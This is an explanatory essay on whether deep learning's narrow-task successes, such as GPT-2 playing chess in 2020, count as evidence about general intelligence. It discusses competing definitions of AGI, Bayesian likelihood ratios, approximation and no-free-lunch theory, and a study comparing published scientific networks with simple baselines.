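# Do deep learning's results on narrow tasks tell us anything about general intelligence?

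## The 2020 dispute over GPT-2's chess, and the terms it turns on

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose settings a computer adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Its best-known successes have come on narrow tasks, which have fixed inputs, fixed outputs and a fixed score, such as winning at chess, sorting photographs into labelled classes or forecasting tomorrow's electricity demand. General intelligence is a looser idea. It is roughly competence over a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, and researchers have not agreed how to measure it. They also have not agreed whether a new record on a narrow task should change estimates of how near general machine intelligence is. A common objection to reading much into such records is that a far simpler method often does the same task as well,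 in which case the network's success shows little.

An exchange from 2020 covers most of this disagreement. On 6 January, the blogger Scott Alexander published *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (2020), which describes a game he had played against GPT-2, a program OpenAI had built to predict text. Alexander played White and, by his own account, plays once every couple of years. The game was poor but recognisable as chess. GPT-2 gave away its queen on move 14 and captured one of his rooks on move 16, and Alexander checkmated it on move 26.

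Alexander had argued the year before that GPT-2 was more than an essay generator, and that if a problem could be written as text, the same program might be able to learn it. His friend Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, had tried this with poetry and then with folk tunes, using a notation that writes a score in letters. Chess was next. Players have recorded millions of games in a compact notation ("1. e4 e5 2. Nf3" gives the first three moves), and a program that predicts how such a record continues also proposes a move. Branwen's collaborator Shawn Presser had a version running within a week. Presser trained the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model on more than three million games from players with an Elo rating (a number computed from game results) above 2000, which is strong club level. Training took about a day on 140 of Google's machine-learning chips.

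Alexander ended the post by asking how impressed anyone should be that one AI could write poems, compose music and play chess when nobody had designed it for any of them. He did not know, and thought the result might imply more if somebody made the program play well. By 2023 Nicholas Carlini was getting remarkably good play from a later OpenAI model, in positions that had never occurred online. "One AI" here means one design, which Branwen and Presser trained separately on each kind of text, so the evidence concerns the design and the training method more than any single trained network.

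### How a text predictor plays chess

A neural network is easiest to understand as an equation with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which is how George Hosu, an engineer on the machine-learning library MindsDB, explained it in a 2019 interview on Podcast.__init__. Suppose that advertising revenue depends only on the number of viewers. Then revenue = *a* × viewers, and a computer can find the parameter *a* by starting from a random value and correcting it until the line fits past data. If 1,000 viewers brought in $20 and 2,000 brought in $40, it ends at *a* = 0.02. A neural network has millions of parameters or more, and its graph can curve, so it can fit far more complex relations than a straight line can. Given the pixels of a cat, an untrained network may return numbers that stand for "elephant". An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how far to move each parameter to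 bring the output nearer to "cat", and the computer repeats the correction many thousands of times. Hosu added that much the same network can classify images or audio.

GPT-2 is a transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a short chunk of text such as a word or part of a word. Training raises the probability of the token that came next. The distinctive part of the design is attention, which computes how much each earlier token should count towards the prediction. In the game against Alexander, for instance, Black's bishop went to g7 on move 3 and stayed there until move 25. Attention lets the model use that early move directly when predicting a much later one.

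This way of choosing moves explains how GPT-2 lost its queen. One of Alexander's readers ran the game through a chess engine and observed that Alexander's amateurish moves happened to resemble a standard opening, the Indian Game. Moving the queen to a5 often gives check in such positions. GPT-2 played that move, but White's queen was now on e1, where it could capture GPT-2's queen. Branwen added that GPT-2 was handicapped because it received only the list of moves and had to reconstruct the board from it every time, whereas DeepMind's game-playing network MuZero receives the whole position.

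Another reader noted that GPT-2 was continuing a game record rather than trying to win. After a blunder, the most likely continuation may be one in which both players blunder. Presser tried to counter this by starting each record with high ratings for both players and a win for the program's side. Even so, GPT-2 may have learned more about chess than the quality of its moves suggests.

### George's argument and the replies

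On the discussion forum LessWrong a user called George, very probably the same George Hosu to judge by his username, saw nothing in the episode to be surprised at. Put in order, his comments make this argument:

1. Any model with enough parameters can learn any solvable task whose inputs and outputs fit its format, given enough training. GPT-2's 1.5 billion are more than enough for chess.
2. Far smaller models have already learned the game. George put them at 0.01% of GPT-2's size, or about 150,000 parameters. He also reckoned that a single graphics card could train the equal of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, in minutes.
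3. Since enough training solves everything in principle, accuracy and training time are what distinguish one method from another, and training time on a simple task is the best available guide to training time on a harder one.
4. GPT-2 took hours or days to reach a worse standard than a program that trains in minutes. Its chess is therefore no ground for surprise, and its sheer size suggests, if anything, that it will generalise badly.

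The universal approximation theorems support the first premise, but they guarantee only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. A commenter replying to George made a similar point about chess. Analysing every line of play to the end would solve the game, but nobody does it because it would take too long. George replied that this was his whole point, and the reason he wanted people to talk about training time.

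In his second premise, George confuses two techniques that have little in common beyond the word "tree" when he calls the superior program a "decision tree based model" in the manner of Deep Blue.

A decision tree is a classifier, learned from data, that reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. A bank's tree might first check whether an applicant missed a payment last year. If so, it predicts default; otherwise, it checks whether the loan exceeds half the applicant's income, and continues this way until it reaches a prediction. The computer chooses the questions and cut-off points that best separate past borrowers who repaid from those who did not.

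Game-tree search is a way of looking ahead through possible moves and replies, and it need not involve any learning. Another of Alexander's readers set out the procedure. The program lists every legal move from the current position, every reply to each, and so on until time runs out. It gives each position at the end of a line a score, high if the position is good for the program, and then works backwards:

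value of a position = the highest value among the next positions, if the program is to move
value of a position = the lowest value among the next positions, if the opponent is to move

Suppose the program can play A or B. After A, the opponent can choose between replies worth +3 and −5 to the program; after B, between replies worth +1 and 0. The program assumes the opponent will choose the lower-valued reply, so it values A at −5 and B at 0. It therefore plays B, even though A could lead to the best outcome, +3.

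Deep Blue relied mainly on this kind of search, with a scoring function that its engineers had largely built by hand. That weakens George's comparison with GPT-2's day of training. A search program does most of its computing while it plays, and much of its chess knowledge comes from people, so its training time is short for reasons unrelated to efficient learning.

George was nonetheless asking for something that good practice in machine learning requires. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule: say, 1,000 emails that a program must mark as spam or genuine. A score on it means little alone. If 900 of the emails are genuine, a rule that always answers "genuine" gets 90% without looking at any of them. Such a rule is a trivial predictor. Now suppose that a deep network gets 98% and a decision tree 96%. The tree here serves as a simple baseline, a cheap and well-understood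 method that shows how much of the score needs nothing more elaborate. One can express its strength as the share of the gap between the trivial predictor and the network that it closes:

baseline strength = (96 − 90) / (98 − 90) = 0.75

In chess the figure would be above 1, because ordinary chess programs beat GPT-2 with ease.

Whether that settles anything depends mostly on the third premise. Training time on chess can be used to rank methods at chess but not at poetry, which a chess program cannot write however long it is trained. Alexander was interested in how a method performs across a range of tasks, and finding that out requires trying it on several.

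George answered that for each new problem one could run an architecture search, a procedure that tries many network layouts and keeps whichever learns best. A transformer that handled three different tasks would impress him only if a good search could not solve the same three equally fast. This is a much better baseline than Deep Blue, since it compares one general method with another, but George cited no results for it. He complained that nobody had shown GPT-2 to have more potential to generalise than the alternatives, but without a comparison nobody could rule it out either. Scaled-up transformers later became the basis of general-purpose language models.

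George's critic said people were worried because GPT-2 was bad at everything yet better than random, and they wondered how long it would be before something was good at everything. That might happen suddenly, or only after a thousand slight improvements over centuries. On this view, it hardly matters how badly GPT-2 played chess, because weak but above-chance results on many unrelated tasks are what one would expect from an early version of a general system. But one would expect the same results from a large, flexible function fitted to one dataset after another, which is how George saw GPT-2, and one can't tell from a game of chess which of the two it is.

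The critic guessed that GPT-2 could do almost any task that consists of moving symbols around, though badly, perhaps including solving Rubik's cubes. The critic guessed it could not play StarCraft, a fast strategy game with a vast number of possible actions. George thought even the most basic network might be able to play StarCraft, given enough parameters and the right training environment. Comparing the program with people on a task or notation new to both, as suggested elsewhere in the thread, would have tested more than either guess.

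### What chess would be evidence of

Neither side defined general intelligence. *Artificial general intelligence is here and it's useless*, an earlier essay that a commenter in the thread seems to have credited to George, takes living people as the standard. Its author counted some 7.7 billion existing general intelligences, most of them for hire at under two dollars an hour, and doubted that a definition of intelligence exists. People can roughly agree on what average intelligence is, but they disagree about who is cleverest, and a test that describes ordinary minds well stops being informative once engineers build systems to score highly on it.

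Others have been more willing to define the term, but their definitions conflict. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) applied the main ones to the claim that current systems are already general because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on human psychometrics, learning efficiency and DeepMind's ladder of capability levels did not, and an economic definition was inconclusive without evidence that the systems can replace workers. One person did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Still, the definitions are based on different measures, and applying them to GPT-2's chess would also lead to different assessments.

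People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the statistical factor common to all the tests *g*. In the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) underlies nearly all major IQ tests, *g* sits at the top of a hierarchy. Below it are broad abilities such as fluid reasoning, memory and processing speed, and below those are dozens of narrow ones. *AI Evaluation* (2014) distinguishes tasks from abilities, which it defines as properties of an individual that allow it to perform well in a range of tasks. General intelligence is the ability that covers all cognitive tasks. On this definition, a chess result is evidence of general intelligence only if performance at chess correlates with performance on other cognitive tasks. Such correlations hold among people, but researchers have to establish them separately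 for programs. They may be absent there, since a champion chess engine can't read a sentence.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter took people out of the definition. For them intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and in 2007 they wrote it as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent, V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates μ, so simple environments count for more. Chess contributes one term to the sum. In a toy version with ten equally weighted environments, a specialist that scores 1.0 in one and 0 in the other nine averages 0.1, while a dabbler that scores 0.2 in all ten averages 0.2. The measure therefore rewards being bad at everything but better than random, provided that a single agent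 does it all; three separately trained copies of GPT-2 would count as three agents. Nobody can compute the sum exactly, because no general procedure finds K. As Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter conceded that there are practical obstacles to turning their measure into a usable test.

François Chollet's 2019 definition equates intelligence with how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the generalisation. Skill alone is little evidence of intelligence, since a designer can produce it with data or hand-written rules. This counts against GPT-2, which trained on three million games when a person needs far fewer to reach the standard of Alexander's game, but it also counts against Deep Blue,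 whose scoring function was built by hand. Of all the definitions, this one is closest to George's concern with training time, yet it doesn't support his chess comparison. Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks apply the definition using puzzles that people solve easily. Aguilera Briones reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private set.

A checklist is the most concrete option for defining general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory into ten domains worth 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% in total and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got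 full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Chess has no domain of its own. It might bear on planning, one of five abilities under on-the-spot reasoning, so even perfect play would barely raise the total.

Adding up the domain scores lets strength in one domain make up for the absence of another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* objects that a person with an extreme deficit in one faculty usually cannot function normally. It instead recomputes the score under a range of averaging rules, some of which lower the score sharply when one domain is weak. Under the geometric mean, which multiplies the domain scores together before taking a root, GPT-5's single zero would make its total zero.

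Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, argues that researchers want agents that can do arbitrary human jobs but judge them by their performance on narrow individual tasks. Hawkins proposes testing them on whole pieces of work instead. One such test would train a system only on material that predates the Bitcoin white paper, give it the paper's references, and see whether it can produce something equivalent, an outcome that GPT-2's chess would not help anyone predict.

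Most of these definitions treat humans as the model of generality, which Goldfeder and colleagues reject. They argue that evolution fitted people to the tasks survival required, and that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Their main example is chess, which they say humans are bad at. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player of all time, is good by human standards but loses to programs that are not particularly hard to write. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain, like an idealised computer, could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

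That answer has the same form as George's point about GPT-2, that what a system could learn with unlimited resources matters much less than what it learns with the resources it has. It works well against the appeal to idealised computers, but less well against "general" in its ordinary sense, which requires competence over a wide range of tasks but not the best possible performance at any of them. A person who loses to a chess program can still learn to drive, keep accounts and nurse a patient.

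If even the best human chess is weak by any absolute standard, as the Carlsen example suggests, a program that beats it has met a low standard and has not come closer to the breadth that people have. Goldfeder and colleagues would replace the term AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the capacity to learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and to fill in where humans are incapable. They would track progress towards it by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. This returns to George's training time, but measures it over many tasks. The time that GPT-2's design needed for chess would then be worth knowing mainly alongside the times it needed for poems and tunes.

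## When a narrow result counts as evidence: the theory

People who disagree about what a chess result shows often have different claims in mind. Three of these are easy to run together:

- the system hypothesis: this trained system is already general;
- the method hypothesis: this way of building systems would produce a general one if engineers scaled it up with more data, parameters and computing power;
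- the timing hypothesis: general AI will arrive sooner than people had thought.

The game in *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* was not evidence for the system hypothesis, because GPT-2 learned chess only through separate training and played it badly. It could still have been evidence for the method hypothesis, because the same design had also worked for poems and folk tunes. Whether it was evidence about timing depended on the reader's expectations, since someone who already expected scaled-up transformers to become general by 2040 had no reason to change that date.

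*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 essay on LessWrong, first asks whether language models' failures at planning reflect a real limit, then whether scaling would remove that limit, and then whether extra software around the model could get past it. If the limit is real and neither scaling nor extra software overcomes it, getting from current methods to general AI will take at least one breakthrough, and general AI is less likely to arrive soon.

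Two readers thought the link to dates was weaker than that. One pointed out that if language models lack some ingredient, a smaller system that has it might overtake them, and powerful AI could then arrive earlier than the trend lines suggest. The other thought scaling transformers might be enough in theory, but expected language models to become good enough to automate the search for a better design, which would become general sooner. On this view, general AI could arrive soon whether or not the method hypothesis is true of transformers.

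### Likelihood ratios

How far a result should move an estimate depends on how probable the result was if the hypothesis is true, and how probable it was if the hypothesis is false. The first number divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule is simplest when one writes probabilities as odds, so that 10% becomes 1 to 9:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone gives the method hypothesis a probability of 10%, and a network built by that method then does well at a task. If the probability of success was 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.8 if it is false, the ratio of these probabilities is 1.125. The odds rise from 1/9 to 1/8, a probability of about 11%. For a harder task, where the probability of success was 0.5 if the hypothesis is true and 0.05 if it is false, the ratio is 10. The odds then rise from 1/9 to 10/9, a probability of about 53%.

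Even a promising method might well have failed at the harder task, yet success there is far stronger evidence. So "a general system would be good at this" is a poor argument on its own, since a general system would also be good at adding two numbers. The strength of the evidence depends on how often a system with no prospect of generality would have managed the same thing.

We can estimate that number from a simple baseline. Suppose a decision tree with a few dozen questions predicts loan defaults as accurately as a deep network does. Hardly anyone thinks larger decision trees would be generally intelligent. So the task doesn't need whatever general intelligence consists of, and a network without it would probably have got the same score. If we put the probability of that at 0.8 or more, the likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.8, or 1.25, because no probability is greater than 1. The result can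 then raise an estimate of 10% to about 12% at most.

The estimate is more reliable when the baseline closely resembles the system being tested. Deep Blue would have easily beaten GPT-2 at chess, but people had programmed in most of its chess knowledge, so its success is a poor guide to how often a text predictor trained only on lists of moves would learn to play a recognisable game. A closer baseline would be a crude text predictor trained on the same three million games, such as one that looks up which move most often followed the last few. If that predictor had also lasted 26 moves against Alexander, GPT-2's game would have been very weak evidence.

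### Why failing can count for more than passing

Suppose a general system would solve a puzzle that is easy for nearly every adult with probability 0.95, and a system that is not general would solve it with probability 0.6, perhaps because it has seen similar puzzles in training. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6, and raises the probability that the system is general from 10% to 15%. A failure has a ratio of 0.05/0.4, or 0.125, and lowers that probability from 10% to 1.4%. The failure is stronger evidence because a general system would seldom fail such an easy puzzle.

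Matching a simple baseline is weak evidence for generality, as other passes are. It would be evidence against generality only if a general system were less likely than a non-general one to reach that score, and there is rarely any reason to think so. People who reply "a decision tree can do that too" sometimes treat the match as evidence against generality anyway. Losing to a baseline doesn't count for much either when the baseline is a specialist. Magnus Carlsen, for example, has general intelligence but loses to chess programs.

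Anyone who would lower their estimate after a failure must also raise it a little after a pass. In the example, the system has a 63.5% overall chance of passing, and the average of the two possible new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, equals the original 10%. A critic who would have counted bad chess as evidence against GPT-2's design can't consistently treat passable chess as uninformative.

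*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* relies on failures of this sort. Language models in mid-2024 did badly at rearranging coloured blocks into a required order, at scheduling meetings, and at the ARC visual puzzles. When researchers renamed the objects and actions in the block problems, even the largest models solved almost none. The essay argues that a system capable of general reasoning should have solved tasks so easy for people, and that the models' successes elsewhere may come from extending examples in their enormous training data.

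But a failure is informative only if the test is easy, and some of these tests had faults. The disguised block problems contained instructions in which one object could "feast" another, and some versions replaced ordinary words with random strings, which most people would fail. A reader who checked the planning benchmark found a 14-day trip that required 5 days in Bucharest, 4 in London and 7 in Reykjavik, which add up to 16 unless a day of travel counts towards two cities. If a general system would fail such a test 70% of the time and a non-general one 90%, a failure lowers the estimated probability that a system is general only from 10% to 8%.

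Even a fair test may give stronger evidence about a system than about the method behind it. The essay reports an argument from the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken that the models failed mostly because they were unreliable. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 15-step plan only 46% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it will complete 93% of such plans, without acquiring any new kind of ability. On this account, the failures were strong evidence against the system hypothesis for the models of the day, but only weak evidence against the method hypothesis. OpenAI's o1-preview later did much better on the block problems, both plain and disguised, and the essay's author added a note that this should shift opinion significantly towards language models being capable of general reasoning.

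### When ten results are worth one

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of many narrow successes assumes that the results are independent. Ten independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would multiply the odds by 1,024. Odds of 1 to 9 would become about 114 to 1, raising the probability from 10% to about 99%.

Independence is a strong assumption here. It means that once we have settled whether the hypothesis is true, learning one result tells us nothing more about the next. In general, the ratio for each new result has to take account of the earlier ones:

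ratio for the new result = P(new result, given the earlier results and the hypothesis true) / P(new result, given the earlier results and the hypothesis false)

Suppose that all ten successes have a single cause, so that whenever the first occurs the other nine follow, whether or not the hypothesis is true. The first still has a ratio of 2, but the others each have a ratio of 1, so the ten together raise the estimate from 10% to only about 18%. If they come from three separate causes, the combined ratio is 8 and the estimate rises to 47%. Ten successes can therefore justify anything from a small increase in the estimate to near certainty, depending on how many separate causes they have.

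GPT-2's poems, tunes and chess are a small example of this. George's explanation was that a big enough model can fit almost anything in a suitable format, which would be a common cause of all three. If he was right, anyone who had seen the poems should have expected the chess, so the chess added little evidence. His critic thought that an early general system would be slightly good at everything. The results support that view only if they are at least partly independent of each other. Researchers can measure how strongly success on one task correlates with success on another, but neither side had such measurements in 2020.

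### What universal approximation guarantees

George claimed that nobody should have been surprised, because GPT-2 would have learned some chess whether or not its design had any wider promise. In a likelihood ratio, this is a claim about the denominator, the probability of the result if the design had no wider promise. He based it on the general principle that a model with enough parameters can learn any solvable task. The nearest mathematical result is universal approximation.

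A class of functions is a universal approximator if, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any positive tolerance, some member of the class stays within that tolerance of that function everywhere in the region. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains that networks with a single hidden layer have this property under mild conditions. *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2019) proves a version for transformers, which covers continuous functions from one sequence to another.

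With one input, the proof is simple. Suppose the input runs from 0 to 1 and the target curve's slope stays between -1 and 1. A network can stay within 0.01 of the curve by dividing the range into 100 equal intervals, with a hidden unit at each boundary that switches on when the input passes it. Each unit adds the change in the curve's height since the previous boundary, so their sum is a staircase that follows the curve.

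A grid that fine has 100 cells for one input, but 100¹⁰ for ten inputs, which is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. For some well-behaved functions, much smaller networks are enough. Barron's theorem, which Zhao contrasts with the universal approximation results, gives a class of functions for which the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*k* as the number of hidden units *k* grows. But universal approximation by itself puts no limit on the size of the network.

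According to Zhao, a trained network is useful only if a good set of parameters exists, training finds it, and the resulting function works on new data. Universal approximation concerns only whether such parameters exist. Polynomials are universal approximators too, and nobody would have expected a polynomial fitted to three million chess games to play competitively against Alexander. So universality can't be the reason to expect GPT-2 to do so.

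Theory about training helps George more. Proofs of approximation usually pick the network's weights by hand, and *Approximation and Gradient Descent Training with Neural Networks* (2024) notes that this leaves it unclear what trained networks can achieve. It proves error bounds for networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. An earlier paper, *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (2019), shows that gradient descent can efficiently fit a deep network to its training data once the number of parameters is roughly proportional to the number of examples. It also reports that networks of this size did well on new examples when the data were natural but not when they were random, so whether a network that fits its training data has learned anything beyond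 them depends on the data.

Another problem is how much data a network needs. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, considered a learner that sees a function's values at sample points and knows only that some network approximates the function well. To guarantee an error below ε everywhere, any such learner needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^d, where d is the number of inputs. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 with ten inputs takes ten billion samples. This holds for every training algorithm that works from samples, including those in everyday use. Polynomial approximation has no comparable gap between the accuracy that is possible in principle and the accuracy that can be achieved from samples.

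The results are much better if only the average error has to be small. Some methods then have an error that falls roughly as 1/√*m* with *m* samples, regardless of the number of inputs, although Grohs and Voigtlaender warn that such a method may be too slow to run. All of these results are for the worst case, and chess may well be easier than that.

A score on a narrow task is an average of this kind over the inputs the task contains. A function with a small average error can still be badly wrong on rare inputs, such as the unusual position in which GPT-2 lost its queen. General intelligence includes competence in unfamiliar situations, so the guarantee that theory can offer easily, a small average error, is the less relevant one.

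George may still be right about GPT-2, but his first premise can't support his argument because, read literally, it would prove too much. If enough parameters and training suffice for any solvable task, they suffice for a very wide range of tasks at once, and the method hypothesis is already close to true. George avoided this conclusion by making training time the issue, but universal approximation implies nothing about training time. His better evidence was that much smaller models had already learned chess. That baseline would raise the denominator without any theorem.

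### No free lunch, and the reply from simplicity

Another family of theorems, known as the no-free-lunch theorems, seems to point the opposite way, towards expecting no learner to succeed. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give a simple example in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. Each morning for three days, you predict whether your oatmeal will be tasty, using only your experience of the previous days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for predicting. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last, so averaged over all eight it is wrong half the time. A rule that predicts that the future will resemble the past therefore does no better on average than one that predicts the reverse.

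David Wolpert, who proved the best-known theorems of this kind in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. If that described our world, GPT-2's chess would be a fluke and would predict nothing about other tasks. George could not use training time on a simple task to predict training time on a harder one, because performance on one problem is no guide to performance on any other when every possible problem is weighted equally. His architecture search would be no better than choosing a network at random.

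The equal weighting produces the result. If every continuation of the past is equally likely, past data carry no information about the future, so the theorem shows only that learning is impossible under that condition. Wolpert replied that other weightings need a justification too, and that as many of them favour one algorithm as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he has given no reason for his own weighting, or for assuming that learning problems come from any fixed distribution.

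They do accept the weaker claim that any algorithm that takes in only data will perform badly in some situation where another algorithm performs well. Every such learner has a built-in bias, which suits some problems and not others. This rules out a learner that is good at everything learnable, but general intelligence, in the sense of competence over a wide range of tasks, doesn't require one.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the problems people care about have enough in common for one bias to suit most of them, and that the common feature is simplicity. They measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data, which is the K in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. Almost all possible data are complex by this measure. Fewer than one string of bits in 500,000 has a program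 even 20 bits shorter than the string itself. An average over all possible datasets is therefore almost entirely an average over noise. But when Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, including image collections and a range of tables, most came out far smaller than random labels could have.

They then looked for a matching preference in the networks. In one experiment they took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into a small picture, with one pixel for each column. They trained a convolutional network on the pictures. Such networks look for local patterns in images, and these pictures had none, yet the networks predicted the labels well. A bound on the error accounted for most of this performance:

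error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here K is the length in bits of a compressed description of the trained network, n is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. If the description takes 1,000 bits and there are 100,000 examples, then with 99% confidence the error on new data is at most six percentage points above the training error. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so even a very large network can have a tight bound if its compressed description is short.

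Language models have a similar bias toward simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i, and measured the probability that versions of GPT-3 assigned to each. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas became more complex, and the bias was stronger in the largest version than in the smallest. Even untrained copies of GPT-2, with random parameters, produced repetitive sequences far more often than chance would.

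This gives George a better reason not to be surprised than universal approximation does. Game records are full of regularities, and transformers are biased towards regularities even before they are trained on any games. The airline experiment also supports him, since a small image network that learns to predict delays is clearly not a general intelligence. So a network can be versatile, in that people can retrain it for one unrelated task after another, without being close to general. That raises the denominator for GPT-2's poems, tunes and chess. Versatility is also a plausible common cause of all three, so they should count for less than three independent results.

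Another calculation in the same paper supports his architecture search. Someone who picks the best of 100 million models by their scores on 20,000 held-out examples can be 99% sure that the chosen model's true error is within 3.4 percentage points of its measured error. Choosing among many candidates therefore makes the measured error only slightly less reliable, though training 100 million models would take a great deal of computing.

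George's other inference, that GPT-2's size suggested it would generalise badly, is weaker. If generalisation depends on the length of the description rather than the number of parameters, size alone is no reason to expect it to be poor. Among the GPT-3 models, the preference for simplicity also grew with size.

It is less clear how much of general intelligence a preference for simplicity can explain. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) is sceptical of attempts to explain deep learning's success by a universal preference for simple hypotheses. Any predictor can be described as favouring what is simple in some language, so what counts as simple depends on the language chosen. He also presents an argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that any predictor a computer can run will fail to learn some sequence that a computer can generate. At each step, the next item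 in that sequence is whichever of 0 and 1 the predictor rates at 50% or less. The program for the sequence is only a few lines longer than the predictor itself. Sterkenburg treats a match between a network's bias and some real data as a starting point for establishing which kinds of data the bias suits and which it doesn't.

Goldblum and colleagues name some problems that don't suit transformers. A transformer spends a fixed amount of computation on each input, so it can't carry out many short algorithms that take more steps than this allows. On problems with a recursive structure, it tends to learn shortcuts that fail on new cases. Writing out intermediate steps helps, although they hold that a limited context still prevents it from computing everything a computer can. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* cites proofs that transformers working step by step are capable of general reasoning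 in principle, but acknowledges that these don't show that training on text will produce such reasoning. Universal approximation theorems likewise don't show that a network will learn what it can represent.

Theory therefore broadly supports George's expectation but doesn't supply the number he needed. Suppose he would have given GPT-2's chess a probability of 0.9 whether or not the method hypothesis was true. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1, and an estimate of 10% doesn't change. A reader who found the chess more surprising might have said 0.9 if the hypothesis was true and 0.5 if it was false, which would raise a 10% estimate to about 17%, so the disagreement over that game would amount to about seven percentage points.

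## Specialised deep networks against simple baselines

Theory does not settle how easily a method with no prospect of generality could match a deep network. Researchers can estimate this by taking a task on which a network got an impressive published score and running a much simpler method on the same data. For years they did this one paper or one field at a time. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) did it for 36 papers from many fields at once.

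### Thirty-six published networks

The papers appeared between January 2024 and September 2026 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. Each used deep learning to make a scientific prediction, such as how well a compound dissolves, where in a cell a protein ends up, or how much force a finger exerts.

Ellington and colleagues reconstructed one task from each paper, with its inputs, correct answers and scoring rule, and gave it to Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic language model. The model wrote a program that learned the task from training data, ran it once, and submitted predictions for test cases whose answers it couldn't see. The program had 30 minutes on four ordinary processors, with no graphics card, internet connection or pretrained networks. The researchers repeated this five times per task and took the median of the attempts that produced a score.

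To compare tasks that use different units, they calculated the strength of each baseline, as in the example of the spam filters:

baseline strength = (baseline's score − trivial predictor's score) / (network's score − trivial predictor's score)

Suppose the trivial predictor scores 0.50, the network 0.80 and the baseline 0.785. The strength is then 0.285/0.30, or 0.95. The formula also works for errors, where lower is better, because the numerator and denominator both change sign.

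Across the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5%. The mean was lower, at 85.7%, because six tasks had strengths below 50%. The baselines matched or beat the published score on 12 tasks.

The exercise resembles the architecture search that George proposed as a baseline for GPT-2, except that a language model did the searching and its competitors were specialised networks. A simple program could have scored nearly as well as most of these networks. Learning that a deep network can predict some property of a molecule should therefore barely change anyone's estimate of how near general intelligence is.

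### What a strength of 95% leaves out

Some of these baselines were not very simple. The researchers asked for a reasonable baseline and relied on the time limit and modest hardware to keep it simple. Of the 157 programs that produced a score, 85 used gradient-boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. But 47 used PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. Where a small network matched a published one, the result shows that the published network was more elaborate than it needed to be, but not that the task could be done without a neural network.

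Another 23 attempts produced no score, nearly all because of ordinary programming errors. Counting them as zeros lowers the mean strength to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged.

Opus 5 could also read the published score in the documentation for at least 23 of the 36 tasks. This probably helped little, since the documentation revealed none of the test answers and each attempt allowed only one run. A more serious worry is that the model had seen the papers or their data during its own training. An experiment on nine tasks, four of them from the main set, gives some idea of how much that could matter. Ellington and colleagues took away more and more of what the model had to work with:

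| What Opus 5 received | Median strength |
|---|---|
| Full paper, all training data | 0.88 |
| No paper, all training data | 0.82 |
| Abstract, a tenth of the training data | 0.62 |
| Abstract, no training data | 0.17 |
| Abstract, no training data, and no inputs for the test cases | 0.00 |

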